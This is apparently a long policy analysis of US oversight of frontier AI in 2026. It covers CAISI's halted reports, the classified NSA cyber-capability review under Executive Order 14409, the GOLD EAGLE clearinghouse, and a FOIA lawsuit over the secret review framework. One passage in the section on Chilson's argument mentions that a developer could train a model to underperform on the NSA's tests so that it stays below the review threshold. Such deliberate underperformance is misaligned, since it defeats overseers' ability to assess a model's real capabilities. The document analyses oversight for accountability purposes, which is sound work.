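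The GLM-5.2 report also shows that CAISI could still publish results for American models when it needed a comparison. It includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington that spring, scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI had tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off. Since it published these scores in an appendix to a report on a Chinese model, it is hard to see why a report on Mythos Preview would have to omit them.

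### The administration's reasons and the replies

The administration has said little in defence of the halt. The instruction was tied to EO 14409, which suggests a temporary pause while agencies settled who would do what. When the Journal asked about it, the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not explain why publication had to stop. She said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

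Officials could have made a better case by arguing that published cyber scores might reveal classified information. Under EO 14409, both the benchmark for cyber ability and the threshold for extra scrutiny are classified. If CAISI published each new model's scores on similar tasks, a foreign government could check which models the US government had selected for extra scrutiny and estimate the threshold from their scores. That risk might justify withholding some cyber scores, but not a halt to all model assessments, and it has almost no bearing on the old announcement of who had signed agreements.

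Some officials saw the halt as a dispute over control of testing. They told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, then an adviser to the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow down releases.

An objection also came from within the president's own party. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He supported a large role for the National Security Agency, the government's main electronic spying and code-breaking service, but argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. OpenAI, which submits its own models to CAISI,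 asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. This weakens any claim that CAISI's testing deters companies, although OpenAI was defending the centre as a whole, not its reports in particular.

In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that CAISI's lack of authority was a deeper problem than its lack of reports. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models a few days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer also noted that the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found less, or the companies may not have reported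 what it found, and the centre cannot show which without publishing its own reports.

### Questions from Congress

The questions became more specific in the U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, in which five Democrats asked who would decide whether a model was a risk. They also asked how the administration recorded the changes it pressed companies to make, including informal requests, in order to comply with federal records law and the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives the public a right to many government documents, but if an official asks for a change by telephone and nobody writes it down, there is no document to request later.

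Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. By then Fall had also left, after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was CAISI's acting head.

Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had specifically called for it to examine. The published reports support his complaint. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered party narratives, but neither the DeepSeek V4 evaluation of May 2026 nor the GLM-5.2 report has a section on them. The May evaluation came out before the executive order and the June instruction, so the halt cannot fully explain the omission. CAISI may have stopped running these tests or may only have stopped publishing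 the results.

### A new name and an informal line to the White House

In September President Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the government adopted the term. NIST's topic page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, with senior officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of the leaders Trump named is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

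By November, the White House had also asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The story does not identify the office, so it is unclear whether the new force now directs CAISSI's work. According to the story, the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

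Critics told the Associated Press that politically appointed officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief presents model safety as a security matter for the executive to handle in secret, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Congress gives the centre only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a federal technology loan raised the 2026 total to about $15 million.

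The two sides are describing the same change. An office that reports to the White House may well have more influence over what happens to a model. It also has more difficulty publishing a result that embarrasses the White House, and if the arrangement is informal, outsiders are less able to find out whether anyone asked it to withhold one.

### What the public can learn

The answers to the six questions differ so much by period and by country that one set of answers would mislead.

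| Question | American models, late 2024 | Chinese models, 2025 to July 2026 | American models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a test take place? | Yes, for two models | Yes, for several models | Only if a company or the press reveals it |
| What were the rules? | In outline | In outline, from the AI Action Plan | Very little |
| What was the method? | Largely | Largely, except for private tests | No |
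| What was the result? | Yes | Yes, but nothing on censorship in the reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 | No, apart from scores in reports on Chinese models |
| What followed? | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Did anyone independent check it? | In part, since two governments tested each model | In part, since anyone can rerun the public benchmarks | No public sign of it |

The third row matters most for peer review, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how to answer it. The report describes each benchmark, the hardware, the settings and the safeguards that were active. It also notes that some mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used the developer's recommended prompt. A rule could require a similar report on every American model that CAISI tests, perhaps within 60 days of release, with private questions and dangerous details left out. For models that are never released,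 a dated entry in a public list would be enough.

The rule should also make officials give a written reason whenever they withhold a report. Congress could then examine a reason such as "It would reveal the classified threshold" in a closed hearing. The administration could adopt all of this now without new legislation, but the next administration could drop it just as quickly. This is a reason for the bill to put the centre into law, provided that it also protects the centre's right to publish.

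## The classified review of new models under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments to carry out Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in a new federal review of AI models. The review is voluntary and concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. Its benchmark is classified, for fairly good reasons. But officials have also withheld the framework that explains how the review works, although it is unclassified and they have gone through it with some of the companies whose models it may cover.

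### From benchmark to release

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a civilian agency separate from CAISI) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that reaches a set threshold is a covered frontier model. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a toxin but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

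The order leaves the determination to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on each model. The wording is less clear, because the sentence about the director follows a clause on setting the threshold, while a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. The framework may specify who answers developers, but the public can't read it.

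Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of their models, and the government has to share its assessments with them only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA can test any model that is on sale or free to download, but it usually depends on the developer for access to an unreleased one.

A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The release to partners comes before the public release, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and these organisations receive the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities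 as possible users of covered models. The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before its public release.

Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the order. A full 30 days contains about 20 working days, which the EU's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

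The section on frontier models ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains that both the May draft and the signed order ruled that out.

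### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, for software flaws. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and the people who repair them are struggling to keep up. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, told Cybersecurity Dive that the volume of AI-generated bug reports, some of them startlingly accurate, had overwhelmed them.

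Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. GOLD EAGLE checks the reports and removes duplicates, and a report that meets the standards opens a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that, according to a senior White House official, models such as Anthropic's Mythos would also help look for flaws.

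The deadline for forming the clearinghouse was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". In August, CISA described it more modestly, as an extra reporting channel to supplement existing work. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* said the government's promises were overblown, though the project could help organisations decide what to repair first.

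GOLD EAGLE has an excellent reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since attackers could exploit a list of them, but that reason doesn't apply to its rules. At the launch, officials did not name the participants or explain how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* that the biggest risk for a company was handing over information about its weaknesses without knowing who would see it or how they might use it. The Treasury had already promised banks that it would keep their scan results from regulators, and it was unclear how that promise fitted with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. Unpublished rules may therefore discourage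 the cooperation that GOLD EAGLE needs.

The clearinghouse is separate from the model review, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* confirms that it does not change the review's procedure. Under coordinated disclosure, the established practice for software flaws, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and the details normally become public once a fix is available. EO 14409 sets no comparable end to the secrecy of a model review.

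### Secrecy by necessity, choice and omission

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by its deadline. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and threshold were classified but the framework was not. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration claimed to be talking to "many more" companies.

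The review therefore involves several kinds of secrecy, with different remedies.

| What outsiders cannot see | Grounds for the secrecy | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Necessity: they could help attackers and would spoil the test | Declassification after the test is retired |
| The score that makes a model "covered" | Partly necessity: it shows what the NSA considers dangerous | A description of the threshold in words |
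| The framework's text | Choice | A decision by the White House |
| Which companies take part, and how officials and developers pick trusted partners | Choice | A decision by the White House |
| Whether a given model went through review, and the result | Omission: nobody has a duty to report | A new rule that requires a report |

The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified", and officials have treated the threshold the same way. Publishing an exact score might reveal sensitive information, but a general description such as "able to break into a well-defended company network without human help" would reveal much less and would still let a developer guess whether the NSA will contact it.

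The order's omissions may matter most. It does not require a report to the public or to Congress, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release results or even admit to taking part. If officials had classified the results, they would have had to claim that publication would do harm, but without a disclosure requirement both they and the developer can say nothing.

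### Open models and the limits of the review

Public knowledge of the framework's scope comes from people who attended meetings or spoke to reporters anonymously. Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August and, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, told them that open-weight models were exempt for now but might be included later. Semafor noted that people familiar with the plans had told Politico the review would cover only the top models from American developers and leave out cheaper ones.

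The order contains none of these limits. It defines a covered model only by its cyber ability, regardless of who made it or how they release it. Someone decided on the exemption afterwards, and the public does not know who or why.

The decision needs a good explanation. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. The developer of an open model could also give defenders early access by sending them the weights before posting them publicly. Officials may have thought that few open models would reach the threshold, or worried about discouraging developers from releasing open models. Either would be a legitimate reason, and one that outsiders could dispute.

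The lack of a published explanation for the exemption also invites suspicion. Mitchell noted that Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. She did not report that they discussed the exemption. Publishing an explanation would make it easier to believe that the exemption was unrelated to those meetings.

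### What is known of GPT-6 Astra's review

Developers have discussed only one review of a major model under the new arrangements, that of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He added that working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere" would become more important as models improved.

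Altman's remarks confirm that some review took place. They do not establish whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model, how many days the government had, whether testers could switch off the model's safeguards, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. His reference to safety institutes also leaves some doubt about which agency did the review. CAISI tests OpenAI's models under an older agreement, and Altman may have had that agreement in mind as well as the new framework.

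"Productive" is also OpenAI's own description of the review of its model. The word could describe a review that found a serious flaw in time for OpenAI to repair it, or just a few cordial meetings. If the government had published the dates of access and the number of changes it asked for, readers could tell which was closer to the truth.

### The objections

Critics from across the political spectrum want the framework published. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for its release, and the group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters. That interpretation is important for the clause that forbids mandatory licensing. Companies and courts may disagree about when official pressure amounts to a licensing requirement, and the framework is the obvious place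 to look for the government's view.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Mitchell that the White House had blocked the release of a framework that "shapes access to the most advanced AI models". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a tech-friendly think tank, requested the document under FOIA, and his request led to a lawsuit.

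A more commercial objection is that secrecy favours the companies allowed to see the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large developers can plan a release around the review because they have seen its rules, while a start-up has to guess. The exclusion was not complete, since Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies among those at the August meeting. Even attending may not have helped much, as some attendees felt that officials had given little guidance. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

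### Chilson's line between the benchmark and the programme

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, made the most useful of these objections because he conceded that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works."

His distinction is easy to apply to most of the framework. An attacker would learn nothing about hacking from the deadline for a decision, the agency a developer should contact, the grounds for choosing trusted partners or the way to contest a designation. The same is true of the requirements the order calls for on how the government may use a model during its period of access. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so whether it may use an unreleased commercial model in its own operations is an important question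 about the programme.

Disclosing some facts about the programme would also reveal something about the benchmark. If officials announced that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was covered and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not, a foreign analyst could look up CAISI's ExploitBench scores for both and guess that the NSA's threshold lay between the two models' skill levels. A dozen such announcements would make the guess quite accurate.

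The analyst would learn roughly how much hacking ability worries the government, but would gain no new way to hack. A developer could do more with the information by training a model to underperform on similar tests and so stay below the threshold. But the order already lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, so the secrecy gives little protection against them. Trusted partners may also be able to infer that a model is covered, since that is why they receive it early. Waiting to name covered models would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

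The risk of theft could justify withholding the names of trusted partners until a model's general release, because thieves who want an unreleased model might attack a small utility that has it before they attack its developer. That risk would not justify hiding how officials and developers choose the partners.

Chilson's distinction therefore holds, apart from a few redactions. Publishing every rule of the programme would improve public accountability but would not show that the benchmark works, a problem Chilson did not try to solve. The benchmark's tasks could contain errors like those in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The NSA could publish the number of tasks, how it scores them and how human experts perform without releasing the tasks. A full check would need outside reviewers with security clearances, as several reform proposals suggest.

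### The case for secrecy

Defenders of the framework's secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing, according to Mitchell's sources. The security argument is strong for the benchmark but weak for the framework as a whole, because officials chose not to classify the text and discussed it with a group of companies. A foreign government seeking the contents would have many people to approach, while an American researcher without industry contacts has almost nobody to ask.

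The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and the possibility of later changes is a better reason to withhold a draft than a finished document. With a draft, officials may reasonably fear that companies will plan around a rule that is about to be dropped, or that critics will attack a sentence already marked for deletion. If the finished framework changes, officials can publish a dated new version, which the participating companies will need anyway.

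Semafor's technology columnist offered a third defence in August. He admitted that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and that nobody would accept them for medicines or cars. But he thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding something, because there was not yet much to hide. He argued that no agency can certify a language model as safe, because scientists do not fully understand how these models work. He compared the present to the early decades of aviation, when safety rules had to wait for experience. He saw the review's real use as giving the government a head start on new abilities in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

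He is right that nobody should read a completed review as a safety certificate. The order does not promise one, and its test covers only hacking. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would do little harm, and it would correct anyone who mistook the review for a safety approval. The aviation comparison also weakens his argument, since air travel became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes. The head start is a good reason to keep findings private for a while. It doesn't affect the rules, except that a review designed mainly to help the NSA needs stricter public limits than one designed to protect customers.

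### Whether a voluntary review can bind

Formally, a developer can ignore the review entirely. The order contains no penalty for refusing access, no minimum period of access and no duty to act on what the government finds. It also does not stop a developer from releasing a model that the NSA considers dangerous.

Large developers have still cooperated, some of them before the framework existed. Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the 9 July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. They had the recent example of the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department did not relax until weeks later, after Anthropic had worked with officials on security.

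The order leaves that power intact. Its ban on mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and its closing provisions preserve the authority other laws give agencies. A developer that declines the voluntary review may therefore still face a compulsory order from another department, and it could consider that risk even if no official threatens it.

Designation as a covered frontier model may itself put pressure on a developer. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that the label "isn't voluntary at all", as Breaking Defense reported. A customer or insurer who learned of it might demand extra precautions. Courts could add to the pressure. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) discusses a separate voluntary agreement, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, and argues that such commitments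 can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A judge might likewise ask why a careful developer had skipped the NSA's review, although it would be strange to hold developers to a standard that most of them could not read.

The scheme probably binds the largest companies enough to make them hand over a model, but there is much less evidence that it makes them change one. It hardly binds the government. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, and it provides no appeal for a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model. Five Democratic senators asked about the lack of an appeal, among other things, in August.

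### A new cyber director and a more open accord

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had put the order into effect, left his post on 19 November. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the departure was amicable and timed to let the Senate confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, later cited a person familiar with the change as saying that President Trump had supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job. Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, had reportedly pushed for the firing. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director.

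The change matters to the review because the NSA Director has to consult the National Cyber Director. It also came at a bad time for the government's work on software flaws. The Journal linked a string of failures at banks, airlines and federal agencies to patches for flaws that AI had found. GOLD EAGLE was supposed to help companies apply such patches safely, but neither the Journal nor *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) connected GOLD EAGLE with the failures.

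A permanent successor needs the Senate's approval. If the hearing is after January, Democrats will run it, and they could ask the nominee to promise to publish the framework. That may be quicker than legislation.

Officials have been more open about other parts of AI policy. On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised that the government would soon set out all the laws that apply to AI developers, to build public confidence, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of laws need not include a voluntary framework. But officials evidently saw no danger in publishing deadlines for the September accord, which is also voluntary and involves several of the same companies. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and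 aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

### Answers to the six questions

The public can learn that a review took place only if the developer mentions it, as Altman did, or someone tells a reporter. The order is public and outlines the rules, but the threshold, the exemptions and the grounds for choosing trusted partners are not public. The benchmark is known to measure cyber ability, but not how it does so. No results are public, and no one has disclosed whether a review under the framework delayed or changed a model. There is also no public sign of an independent check. Several agencies have a say in the benchmark, but all of them answer to the president.

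The White House could improve most of these answers by publishing dated versions of the framework, without the passages that describe the benchmark or the physical protection of models. A short notice after each model's general release could give the dates of government access, the number of changes officials requested and the number the developer made. The notice could omit the details of any change that would point to a weakness. A yearly count of developers that refused access would show whether the voluntary scheme was working, and leaving out their names would avoid giving them a new reason to stay away.

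## The lawsuit to obtain the review framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets an agency withhold a record only under one of nine exemptions. The group's lawsuit, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, had not produced the framework by November 2026, but it had made the government list what it was withholding and give legal reasons, some of which look weak.

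### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House announced that the framework was complete, Protect Democracy sent much the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the June order against Anthropic. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, the companies involved in each, and the legal authority for each. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) later stated that the group was not seeking classified information.

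The group also asked the agencies to expedite its request, and the Act gave them ten days to say whether they would. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court. OSTP told the group to deliver its request another way, and the other two agencies did not reply in time. In March, ONCD had promised the "fullest possible disclosure" when it proposed its first rules for handling such requests, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

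On 1 September the group sued and asked for an order requiring the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites earlier cases in which judges in Washington set deadlines so that records would arrive in time for a public decision. One concerned the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was then examining. These precedents are mainly about speed, and an agency can meet such a deadline by explaining why it will release nothing.

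OSTP released 132 pages within two weeks, almost all of them redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, any GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for lists of the companies taking part.

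ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. If the agreement only set a scope and a timetable, the government could claim exemptions without breaking it.

### What the list of withheld records reveals

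The October letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. Without an index, a requester would have to argue about documents it knows nothing about. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits, describes the 30 records as follows.

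| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

According to the index, the messages cleared partners for early access to a covered model. This suggests that the government has treated at least one model as covered, which officials had not confirmed. But the first message is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials may have used the term before they had settled what it meant. They were certainly choosing partners before the rules were final. The June date fits two events described in the complaint: Commerce at first restored Anthropic's Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted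 partners.

The government's entry on legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE lists only a draft of the executive order, dated nine days before President Trump signed the final version. A voluntary programme may not need much authority, since an agency can often ask companies for help without a specific law. Still, the draft includes a discussion of authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, so someone thought the question was worth raising. A fuller analysis may exist in an office that the group did not sue.

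The index lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may never have given companies written terms, or may have missed them in their search.

### Can rules shared with companies be classified?

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified to protect national security. The government applied it to the framework and the 28 messages, warning in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

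That appears to contradict the official who told reporters on 3 August that the framework was unclassified. One innocent explanation is that the seven pages include a classified passage, such as the threshold, that the official was not thinking of. But in that case the Act would require ONCD to release whatever could reasonably be separated from it, and ONCD says it can't separate anything.

This is hard to believe of the whole document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property protection. Releasing a paragraph on how officials must protect a company's trade secrets is unlikely to endanger the country. Classification rules also normally require officials to mark which paragraphs are secret, so a judge could start with those markings.

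Officials may instead have classified the framework after 3 August. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, allows this even after someone has requested a record, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A court could ask who made the decision, when, and at what level. The level is unclear because the order's three levels refer to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage", and the letter's wording matches none of them.

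Sharing a document with companies doesn't by itself prevent classification, because officials may show secrets to company employees with clearances, as NNSA can with some of Anthropic's staff. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would give details to the companies taking part in the process, and officials discussed the framework with a fairly large group on 4 August. If everyone there had a clearance, the classification claim could still hold. If not, officials either disclosed secrets improperly or did not yet regard the framework as secret. The messages raise a similar problem, since most were emails and officials may not send classified information by ordinary email.

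The government has a better argument for withholding the names of trusted partners, given the risk of theft before a model's general release. ONCD would need another security reason to withhold the names of partners for models that have already been released.

### The 2015 law and its expiry date

Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires an agency to withhold. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by protecting them from lawsuits and exempting their reports from public disclosure.

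This claim looks the weakest of the four. The law exempts from disclosure "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that a company shares with the government. A software flaw or the technical traces of an attack would qualify. But the government wrote the framework itself, and a list of customers does not describe a threat. The claim makes sense only for passages that repeat information of this kind from companies, and a set of procedures seems unlikely to contain many.

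The law was also due to expire on 30 September 2026. By the time of the lawsuit, the Senate had passed a funding bill that would extend it to 11 December, and the House had passed a bill without an extension. Protect Democracy expected the House to accept the Senate's version within days, but it is unclear whether Congress renewed the law in time. ONCD relied on the law in October, which suggests that officials thought it still applied. But this is weak evidence of renewal, because the law continues to protect information that companies shared before its expiry date, and every record in the index is dated before 30 September.

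Renewing the law therefore matters more to GOLD EAGLE than to the exemption. A senior official said in July that the project would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. The group had wanted the clearinghouse's terms before Congress voted on an extension, but that deadline had passed by the time of the October letter.

### Customer lists and trusted partners

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. The government has its best case here. According to the index, ONCD derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Few AI developers publish a full list of their customers, because a competitor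 could use the list to poach those customers.

Besides listing customers, the messages record the government's decision about which organisations could use a powerful model first. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company that lost access to two Anthropic models in June. In a statement quoted in the Protect Democracy memorandum, he said that about 100 approved organisations reportedly got early access, and that he could not find out whether his competitors were among them or how to apply.

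A developer's interest in protecting its customer list doesn't justify hiding how officials chose from it. If the messages give reasons for selecting partners, ONCD could release the reasons and redact the names. It could also release the number of partners in each message. If the messages contain only names, ONCD may have little left to release, and the public would still not know the selection criteria.

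### Can a finished policy be deliberative?

Exemption 5 protects documents within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD invoked three privileges under it. The deliberative-process privilege protects advice and drafts that precede a decision, so that officials can argue candidly. The attorney-client privilege protects legal advice. These two fit the draft order well, particularly the discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel.

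The deliberative-process privilege fits the framework much less well. A White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to it. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that Exemption 5 does not cover policies that an agency has adopted as its working law. The government could argue that the framework isn't law because no developer has to follow it, but it can still be working law for officials, since it presumably sets out how they should handle a model that a developer submits.

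ONCD might also argue that the 31 July document was not the final version. But the agencies would then have failed to find the text the White House announced on 3 August. The index calls the executive order a draft but does not use that word for the framework.

Sharing the text with companies weakens the government's claim to this exemption more than its claim to Exemption 1. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to communications between the Interior Department and Native American tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests and so were not part of the agency's internal discussion. AI developers have a commercial interest in the rules for reviewing their models. It would be hard to call the text an internal document if officials gave developers a copy, but the government has a better argument if officials only described it at a meeting.

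The third privilege, for presidential communications, is more likely to succeed. It protects exchanges involving the president and his close advisers and can cover final documents. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported that courts treat it as harder to overcome. In autumn 2026, a judge in a case about a legal memo on boat strikes rejected the government's deliberative-process and attorney-client claims but was still considering the presidential-communications claim.

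This privilege has limits too. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, even though the government had claimed the privilege. The White House had circulated the directive well beyond the president's advisers, and the judge warned against governing by "secret law". It seems at least as hard to argue that a framework written for use with private companies is confidential advice to the president.

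ONCD could also choose not to use the deliberative-process privilege. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that the privilege is discretionary and that requesters have long called it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. Since 2016, the Act has required agencies to foresee actual harm before they use a discretionary exemption. ONCD's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) says its letters to requesters confirm that it has considered such harm. To withhold the framework under this privilege, ONCD would have to explain what harm would come from publishing rules that the companies have already discussed with officials.

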